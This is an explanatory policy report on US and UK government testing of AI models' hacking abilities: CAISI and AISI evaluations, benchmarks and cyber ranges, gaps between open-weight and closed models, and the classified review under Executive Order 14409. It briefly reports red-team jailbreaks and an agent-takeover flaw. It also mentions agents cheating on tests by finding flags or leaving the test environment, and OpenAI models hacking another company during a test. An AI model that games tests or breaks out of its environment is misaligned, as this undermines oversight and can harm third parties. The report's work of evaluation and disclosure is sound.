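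OpenAI points out that the testers had help no real attacker would have. They could see internal information about how the safeguards worked, and OpenAI had turned off the system that normally bans suspicious accounts. Such help makes sense when the aim is to find as many weaknesses as possible in a limited time, but it makes a successful test attack a poor indication of how easily a criminal could do the same.

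### More than 40 evaluations and a handful of reports

By 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but had published full reports on only a few. At least three of the reports dealt with Chinese models:

- NIST published a report in 2025 on three models from DeepSeek, with four American models for comparison.
- NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers a model from Moonshot AI that CAISI tested in November 2025.
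- NIST also published the results of tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026.

In late 2024, the US and UK institutes also published joint reports on two American models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. That brings the total to at least five reports, about one for every eight evaluations.

The public reports may cover an even smaller share of CAISI's work with American companies. NIST gave its count of 40 directly after describing what the agreements make possible, so the count may not include the Chinese models.

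CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro lets readers compare a developer's claims with an independent result. DeepSeek had presented the model as competitive with leading American ones. CAISI ran tests that DeepSeek had not reported, and the model did worse on some of them, including a set of hacking tasks. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not have picked them to make the model look bad. For most of the American models that CAISI has tested before release, nobody outside the government and the companies can make that comparison.

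CAISI published further reports after May, on GLM-5.2 and, with its British counterpart, on Kimi K3. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

There may be good reasons to keep some results private, since a report on an unreleased model could reveal trade secrets and one that described an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Once the developer has released the model and repaired the flaws, neither reason seems strong enough to withhold a short summary. CAISI could list which models it tested, how long it had access to them and whether it tested them without safeguards. That would reveal very little and let outsiders judge how thorough the testing was.

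### Does voluntary testing improve products?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that CAISI's testing improves security, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements". They are clearly right in the sense that CAISI found a way to take over a widely used product, and the attack no longer worked within one business day.

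It is harder to know whether the flaws would have been found without CAISI. OpenAI already had its own security tests and, CyberScoop notes, was also using selected outside testers, who might have found the same flaws soon afterwards. OpenAI credits the discovery to CAISI's unusual mix of skills, which is plausible because the attack required knowledge of both ordinary software and AI agents. Anthropic makes a similar case for using government testers alongside public bounty programmes, which pay anyone who reports a flaw. It says the programmes produce many varied reports, while small expert teams are better at finding subtle problems.

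There is some evidence that the improvements went beyond individual repairs. OpenAI says the British institute judged that the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, the institute's testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. This is the closest either company's account comes to a before-and-after comparison, but it concerns biology rather than hacking and comes from the British side of the work.

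In January 2026, a few months after describing its work with the testers, Anthropic wrote in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences. Failing to find a flaw is also weaker evidence than finding one. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from such tests about how a model behaves in settings the evaluators did not try.

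The published cases are also unlikely to be typical. The companies chose what to describe, and they have reason to present voluntary cooperation as a success while Congress considers making tests compulsory. CAISI also benefits if the cooperation looks successful. NIST's account is three paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies for details. No one has published a list of the changes that CAISI recommended and developers rejected, so it is impossible to say how often its feedback leads to changes.

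A more serious limitation is that both companies stood to benefit from these repairs. OpenAI took a day to fix a flaw that was bad for its business because it let strangers impersonate its customers. Anthropic's redesign must have taken much more work, which is to the company's credit, but it also improved a product that Anthropic wanted to sell. The cases show only that developers will act on feedback that helps them make a better product.

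They provide little evidence about feedback that would mean delaying or cancelling a launch. Suppose CAISI found that a new model was much better at hacking hospitals than its developer had realised, and that the safeguards were too weak to prevent misuse. The right response might be to delay the release for months while competitors went ahead. NPR describes outside evaluators as the weaker party in their dealings with AI companies, and CAISI's agreements give it no publicly known power to require a delay.

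Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos because of the model's hacking ability. It has not said that CAISI's results influenced that decision, which it announced a week before the first report that CAISI was testing the model.

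## How a model's hacking ability is measured

Once testers have access to a model, they have to choose its tasks, and their choice can change which of two models does better. When CAISI compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, GPT-5.5 solved slightly more security puzzles, but Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits.

A model's cyber capability is what it can do in computer security with a given set of tools, budget and amount of human help. The definition includes these conditions because a model that fails on a small budget may succeed on a large one.

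A model's hacking ability is different from what its safeguards allow. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both. In CAISI's tests, the model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused during ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

Testers measure capability by telling the model to attack, and they treat what it tends to do unasked as a separate matter. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) calls an action "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A clumsy model might repeatedly attempt uninstructed attacks that a skilled one never would.

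### Puzzles, exploits and simulated networks

The oldest and cheapest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles. The tester hides a short secret text, the flag, in a program or on a server, and the model has to break in to read it. A computer can check the answers, so testers can run hundreds of puzzles without marking them by hand. Anthropic began its own cyber evaluations in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles. CAISI's main set, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 difficult puzzles from a training platform at Arizona State University.

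The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar suite. It had 95 tasks in four levels of difficulty when AISI tested GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Each task tests a narrow skill, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest usually take someone with ten or more years in the field. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at the hardest level. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the tasks at that level.

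Exploit-development tasks are closer to an attacker's work. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The model can earn credit for up to 16 achievements, from crashing V8 to running any code the attacker chooses.

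The patch shows where the flaw is, so ExploitBench doesn't test whether a model can find flaws, the ability Anthropic emphasised when it announced Mythos Preview. The test is closer to what a criminal does when he studies a newly published patch and then attacks machines whose owners haven't installed it.

The third design is a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model can try a whole attack without doing harm. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

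AISI explains in Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* that real attacks involve dozens of linked steps across many machines, whereas puzzles test skills in isolation. A model with a 95% chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack would finish it only 19% of the time if it could not retry. But models can retry most steps, so their success depends heavily on whether they notice their mistakes and keep going.

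### How the set-up changes the score

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually limit how many a model may use. AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per attempt on the range in April 2026, and the model's performance was still improving at the limit, according to The Decoder. Older models such as GPT-4o soon stop making progress on the range, while the newest improve steeply beyond one million tokens, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. A low limit therefore hides much of the difference between old and new models.

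Testers also count tokens differently. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its narrow tasks. CAISI allows one million "weighted" tokens on its puzzles. Each token the model writes counts as one, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token it reads, including repeats, adds a further 0.02. Repeats add up because an agent rereads much of its earlier work at each step. For example, an agent that wrote 400,000 tokens and read ten million, one million of them new, would have used 830,000 weighted tokens. The two institutes' puzzle scores would therefore not be directly comparable even if the puzzles were the same.

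A model also needs software that lets it run commands and see the results. CAISI uses the same basic agent program for every model in its agent tests, which makes the comparison fair but may not show each model's full ability. Small differences in set-up can also affect scores. When CAISI left out a short instruction that Z.ai recommends for mathematics problems, GLM-5.2's scores on them fell by 5 to 10%. AISI did not specifically tune its set-up for open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

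Safeguards can lower a model's capability score by making it refuse tasks. For its capability tests of GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, CAISI used versions without the developers' filters. It did not test versions with any training to refuse undone, so its scores for these models may still be slightly below what they could do. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI tried again a few times and the model complied.

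Cheating inflates a model's score. Only the flag counts in a puzzle, so a model with internet access can look up a published solution, and a model on a badly configured machine may find the flag in an unprotected file. Some agents have even left the test environment, which is dangerous and also spoils the test. Testers can cut off the internet, but then the model lacks a tool that real attackers have. They can also read the record of what the model did, but this is slow when a single attempt may use 100 million tokens.

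A model's score can also overstate its ability if its developer trained it on the solutions, perhaps by accident. CAISI's hacking scores for GLM-5.2 could have this problem because they come from two public benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ExploitBench. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro included two tests that it considered uncontaminated, but they measured abstract reasoning and software engineering, not hacking.

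There are no settled rules for measuring a model's hacking ability. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI acknowledged that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were only beginning to emerge. The document invited comments on a draft guide until 31 March 2026.

### CAISI's results for three Chinese models

CAISI uses a method that psychologists developed for exams to combine a model's results on many tests into one number. The method estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together from a table of results. It relies on the fact that a student who answers hard questions correctly is probably able, and a question that able students get wrong is probably hard. CAISI treats models as the students and test tasks as the questions.

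On CAISI's scale, as in chess ratings, a model's chance of completing a task depends only on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that completes a task 20% of the time has odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. With 400 more points, its odds are 2.5 and its chance of success is 2.5 / 3.5, or about 71%. The same gain would raise a 1% chance to only about 9%, and a 90% chance to about 99%. A model can therefore improve a lot on this scale while its score on a very easy or very hard test changes little.

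**DeepSeek V4 Pro.** CAISI published its results for this model on 1 May 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of completing a given task (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The widely quoted eight-month gap comes from this comparison, which gives cyber the same weight as each of four other fields, so it isn't a measure of hacking. On the security puzzles alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. CAISI ran only some of the puzzles on DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated the rest of its score from the puzzles' difficulty.

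**GLM-5.2.** By July CAISI had added ExploitBench and calculated a separate scale for hacking. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best hacker of any open-weight model at its release in June, and about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. Z.ai had published no hacking results of its own to compare. CAISI's report gives these scores:

| Model | Security puzzles solved | ExploitBench score |
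|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% | 40.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 48.4% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% (estimate) | not available |

GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview on the puzzles could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of almost three percentage points. Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench is much too large to be due to chance. A single number for hacking ability would not show this difference, which could matter to an agency that wants to know whether criminals will soon be able to turn browser patches into exploits.

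Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make it downloadable by 27 July. CAISI and UK AISI published joint results on 23 July and updated them on 12 August. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

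Kimi K3's score of 32% counts partial achievements, so it does not mean that the model built working exploits for about a third of the flaws. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious achievement, running any code the attacker chooses, while the leading models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. For an attacker who needs full control of the target, the difference between 0 and 20 is much more informative than the difference between 32% and 76%.

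GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score rose from 21.4% in CAISI's July report to 24% in the joint assessment. Neither document explains this small change, which shows that the same model can get different scores on the same 41 flaws.

On the cyber range, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker can try again after failing, and if each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, ten attempts on such a network would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

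### American models on the British range

CAISI has published no comparable range results for Mythos Preview alone, so the best public evidence comes from AISI. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

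Ten attempts are too few to show that the model became twice as good in a month. A model that succeeds half the time in the long run could easily succeed in only three attempts out of ten, just as a fair coin can come up heads three times in ten tosses.

A 95% confidence interval shows which long-run success rates are reasonably compatible with a result. The standard exact method gives roughly 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and roughly 26% to 88% for 6 successes in 10. The intervals overlap from 26% to 65%, so the two versions might be equally good.

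Checking whether intervals overlap is only a rough test, because two results can differ reliably even if their intervals overlap slightly. A more direct calculation supports the same conclusion. If both versions succeeded 45% of the time in the long run, their results would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons.

The newer version of Mythos Preview also finished AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before, including the earlier version. The improvement is probably real, but AISI's results don't show how large it was.

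More attempts would show whether two models' success rates differ. Reliably distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one takes about 40 attempts per model. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full attempt with Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so 40 would cost about $3,400. A government could afford the attempts even if Mythos Preview cost several times as much. Time may be the greater constraint, especially before a release.

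NIST has recommended better statistics for the related problem of deciding what a score applies to. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. NIST illustrated its method with 22 models on three tests, none of them about hacking, but the distinction applies to ExploitBench too. CAISI reports a standard error of only about one percentage point for ExploitBench scores, which may be a fair estimate for the 41 flaws in that test but can hardly account for the uncertainty about how well a model would attack software other than V8.

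AISI has also tried to measure progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over a year, the earlier rate would multiply that time by about three and the later rate by about six. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

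Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used a similar method with ten professional security experts and estimated that the length of tasks models complete half the time has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This agrees fairly well with AISI's estimate, although AISI's is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

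Such trends are hard to extend because the tests are running out of difficult tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that without the limit, AISI could no longer have calculated a reliable figure. The range is also becoming easier for models. By the time of the Kimi K3 assessment, four publicly released closed models had finished it, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Even the August comparison describes an older generation of models, since thezvi's *AI #197* identifies GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model by early December.

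### How far behind are open-weight models?

Officials care about the gap between closed and open-weight models because it gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a capability, developers can monitor its use and ban abusers, but they can't do this for an open-weight model with the same capability.

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding the earliest leading closed model that performed about as well as a new open-weight one, then counting the months between the two releases. Published estimates range from four months to eight, largely because they answer different questions:

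| Tester | Open-weight model | Tests | Similar closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
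| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber range | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

CAISI and AISI both found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to Opus 4.6's, at least on short tasks. The eight-month and four-month figures differ mainly because one is for DeepSeek V4 Pro's general ability and the other is for a newer model's hacking ability.

A model's measured hacking ability also depends on the kind of test. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the range and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to pursue a long plan. AISI gives range results less weight than results from narrow tasks because it has far fewer ranges.

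AISI's summary, which puts the gap at four to seven months, also leaves out DeepSeek's worst result. On the range, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek's gap on that test must therefore have been more than seven months.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates a gap of about four months in overall ability. CAISI's estimate of eight months also concerns general ability, so the difference probably comes from the choice of tests and models. For example, CAISI reports that DeepSeek's model looked only about two months behind the leading American models on the tests that DeepSeek selected. CAISI's eight-month figure is more credible, partly because some of its tests were not public.

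Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models also depend on when they are made. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, put it at five to seven months in early June 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 less than two weeks later. A single strong open-weight release can shorten the gap by months, and the gap grows again whenever closed models improve and no open-weight model follows.

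Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps on the range in July, close to the 16 that Opus 4.6 had completed. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 about five months earlier, so by AISI's method Kimi K3 was roughly five months behind on that test.

None of these figures predicts when an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview. AISI says its results can't show whether open-weight developers will repeat the recent jumps in closed models' ability. The gap between release dates also understates American developers' lead, because they have their models for some time before releasing them. An agency with early access to a closed model therefore has more time to prepare than the published gap suggests, while one that gets access months after release may have lost most of that time.

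Cost affects how dangerous the gap is. AISI calculated that a full attempt on the range, at advertised prices, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6. Repeated attempts help if a model sometimes succeeds, as Kimi K3 did, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

### What a capability score leaves out

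On 24 November 2026 CAISI published a draft guide for comment and announced it in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the government's new term for AI, and uplift is how much a model's help improves what people can do. Uplift depends on the people as well as the model, so testing a model alone can't fully measure it.

*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) describes studies that measure uplift directly. In the simplest design, researchers randomly divide participants into two groups, give one group access to a model, and set both groups the same tasks. Because chance decides who gets the model, a large difference between the groups' results is probably due to the model. According to the paper, comparisons between AI systems often don't adequately show how those systems affect their users.

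Suppose novices can break into a test network 5% of the time alone and 40% of the time with a model, while experts improve only from 80% to 85%. The model has the same capability score in both cases, but it gives novices far more uplift. An agency worried mainly about criminals with little training would then have more reason for concern than one worried mainly about foreign intelligence services.

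The result also depends on what the group without the model may use. If its members may use GLM-5.2, a new closed model will add less than if they have only a search engine. Allowing the group to use existing models like GLM-5.2 is better for deciding whether to restrict a new model, since attackers already have such models. The group should have no AI if the aim is to judge how much AI as a whole has changed the threat.

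Such studies are much harder to run than puzzles. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about the problems and the solutions they were trying, which include shared libraries of tasks and testing systems that track model versions. Tracking is needed because a developer may update a model halfway through a study, so that some participants use a different version from others. A study of hacking also needs enough participants at each skill level, and it is unlikely to recruit real criminals.

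Uplift studies may become less important as models need less help. If a model can carry out a whole attack alone, a novice with access to it can do roughly the same, so a capability test on a range is already a fair guide to what the novice could do. Kimi K3's one complete attack is an early example. But someone still has to choose the target and, on AISI's range, provide the initial access to the network.

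The range also lacks much of what protects a real company. It has no defenders or security software, models face no penalty for actions that would trigger an alarm, and its designers deliberately included a path to full control. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's success only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

Defences could make a large difference. If defenders had a one-in-ten chance of noticing each of 32 steps, they would miss all of them only about 3% of the time. Even if they noticed the attack, a fast model might finish before anyone responded. AISI said in May that its evidence did not show how models would perform against defended company networks. The classified government test for covered frontier models may examine this, but outsiders can't check.

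A high score on cyber tests doesn't lead directly to disaster, as sceptics point out. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of these tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. But this doesn't show whether the model is capable of causing one, because the public version had safeguards that CAISI's test version lacked, and attackers may need time to learn to use a new tool.

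CISA needs to know about uplift more than capability, because it has to advise hospitals and water utilities on which attackers to expect. The published CAISI reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no trial comparing people with and without a model's help. NIST is accepting comments on its draft until 22 February 2027.

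## The covered frontier model and the classified test

CAISI has published some of its hacking tests and results, but the only test that can give a model a special status under US policy is classified, and the NSA has final authority over it. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, calls a model a "covered frontier model" if its cyber capabilities reach a certain threshold. This status only opens an optional process in which the government gets early access to the model and helps decide who else gets early access.

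### What section 3 provides

The text published by the White House gave three officials 60 days to set up the process: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the NSA's director) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through CISA's director).

Under clause (a), they must develop a classified way to benchmark models' advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold. They may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Setting a threshold means choosing tasks as well as a number, and the choice of tasks could matter more. Based on CAISI's published scores, a threshold of 68% on its security puzzles would cover GPT-5.5 but not Claude Mythos Preview, while a threshold of 50% on ExploitBench would cover Mythos Preview but not GPT-5.5.

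Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", under rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners, with the aim of promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure.

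The 30 days end when the first trusted partners receive the model. Many news reports instead count back from the public release, which may come weeks later. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the text.

The government gets formal access to covered models, but it can hardly tell whether a model is covered without testing it or trusting the developer's results. Some sharing must therefore happen before formal access begins, and the order does not describe this earlier sharing.

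Clause (c) bars anyone from reading the section as authority for compulsory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president gave up nothing by including the clause, because he could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute authorizing it. The clause also applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws, including export controls.

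The roles of the main officials differ between the design of the process and the designation of a model:

| Official | Designing the test and framework | Designating a model |
|---|---|---|
| Director of the NSA | Shares the lead | Decides |
| Director of CISA | Shares the lead | Consulted |
| Treasury Secretary | Shares the lead | No named role |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted | Consulted |
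| President's science and technology adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
| Director of NIST | Consulted, for the Commerce Secretary | No named role |

The wording on designation is ambiguous. The order assigns the NSA's director "such a determination" immediately after a phrase about determining the threshold, so this could mean that he sets the threshold, decides which models meet it, or both. Most commentators assume he decides on individual models.

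### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier version about two weeks before, but the White House postponed the signing after the industry complained of overregulation, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Accounts that date the order to May are therefore wrong. The White House document filed with the Federal Register, the government's official journal, is also dated 2 June.

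The earlier outline gave the government 90 days of access to a model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* also mentions reports of a draft that would have made the vetting mandatory.

The redrafting slightly strengthened NIST's position. An earlier draft called for the Commerce Secretary to help with the benchmark, and the revised text adds "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology." This makes it harder for the department to leave NIST out of the work.

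Thirty days leaves little time for a second look like the one that exposed the serious flaw in ChatGPT Agent. But a three-month wait would have badly hurt developers commercially, since a leading model may be overtaken within months. Fewer developers might then have agreed to take part.

### The framework of August

The Office of the National Cyber Director sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which submitted joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Only one of their requests is public. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, citing Politico, says they asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and the White House agreed.

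In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to different groups and compares the results. If the groups include ordinary customers, people outside the company could use a covered model before the government has examined it. The published accounts don't specify whether the exemption covers tests on ordinary customers.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been complete by the deadline. The next day, White House staff went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the text under discussion as a draft, but an official had also confirmed to CBS News that it was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*,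 2026).

People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open-weight models and says that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release.

This definition differs from the one in the order, which depends only on how a model does on a cyber test. "State-of-the-art" is a relative standard. A model that can break into a bank's network in August can still do so the following March, even if better models are on sale by then and it is no longer state of the art. If officials apply the phrase literally, a developer could release a dangerous model without review because other companies already sell better ones.

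The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily share something widely just because it was unclassified.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking for the text to be published. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). There is no sign that the White House had released it by early December. The administration's meeting with developers on 3 December dealt with the separate accord that six companies signed in September (CNA, *US administration officials met with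 signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

### Which models the government has reviewed

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case since the framework was finished. Shortly before OpenAI released the model in September, Sam Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed it, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. He called the process productive and noted that it was not mandatory, adding, "But we of course did it." He did not say how long the review took, what the government found or whether the NSA had designated Astra a covered frontier model. The government could review a model and conclude that it falls below the threshold, although that seems unlikely for Astra.

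In late August, the NSA's deputy director also did not say which companies were participating, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Several other reviews came before the framework, so they aren't evidence of how it works. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* reported. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. In both cases the government got the early access that the framework was meant to provide.

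### Four hard cases

If a Chinese company released an open-weight model that hacked as well as the best American ones, the NSA could download, test and designate it, because the order's threshold is not limited to American or closed models. But the designation would achieve nothing, because early access and the choice of partners are useful only before a release, and anyone could already be running the model. The August framework apparently avoids this problem by excluding open-weight models.

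In June, R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) judged that cheap open-weight models sat below the order's threshold "for now". The threshold is secret, so outsiders can't confirm this, but it is plausible because even Kimi K3, released in July, never achieved full control of its target on ExploitBench.

The exclusion is harder to defend for American open-weight models, which their developers could show to the government before release. One reason to keep it is that a review might discourage American companies from releasing open-weight models while Chinese companies kept releasing theirs. But that reason is about competition, not about how dangerous the models are.

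A second difficulty arises with a model that a company uses only internally. Its developer could ask whether the model is covered, because clause (b) refers to models "under development". But the 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so without one, the time to give access would never come. Such a model can still do harm. In July, OpenAI's own models hacked into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. A company may also use its best model internally for months before selling it, in which case the government would first see the model long after the danger began.

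Models can also become more capable after their release. A hacking score depends on the tools and budget that testers allow, so a model that scores just below the threshold in August may exceed it in October with a better agent program. The order directs agencies to maintain the benchmarking process but doesn't mention retesting released models. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) says any review system should detect important changes made after a model's initial training. She also points out that dangerous abilities increasingly come from several models working together, which a test of one model would miss.

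Ordinary version updates raise the same problem. By early December, OpenAI's latest model was GPT-6.2 Astra. The order does not settle whether an update like this counts as a new model with its own review or as the model the government saw in the summer.

Finally, a developer may decline the review, and the order sets no penalty for doing so. The developer would probably also avoid designation, because the NSA would have too little evidence to designate a model it had never run. After the release, the NSA could test only the public version, with its safeguards in place.

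A large American developer may find it hard to refuse. Campus Technology lists contracts, research funding and export controls among the government's means of pressure. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to suspend its models.

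The timing suggests that OpenAI may have limited the release because it feared being treated like Anthropic. OpenAI said the limited release was the best route to wider availability within weeks, but a company with that fear would probably say the same. No developer is publicly known to have refused a review under the finished framework, so it is unclear what would happen if one did.

### Who becomes a trusted partner

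A trusted partner is an organisation that receives a covered frontier model before its wider release. Early access is valuable because it gives the partner more time to fix flaws in its systems before criminals get a similar model. For example, a bank that can search its systems with the model in May instead of July has about two more months to fix the worst flaws.

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it chose the participants itself. The order involves the government in that choice. De Mooy wrote in early August that roughly 100 organisations had access to restricted models and that nobody had published the criteria for joining them. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments would qualify. That uncertainty is awkward for Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests many of the same models.

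OpenAI gave the government details of its GPT-5.6 partners but did not name them publicly. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

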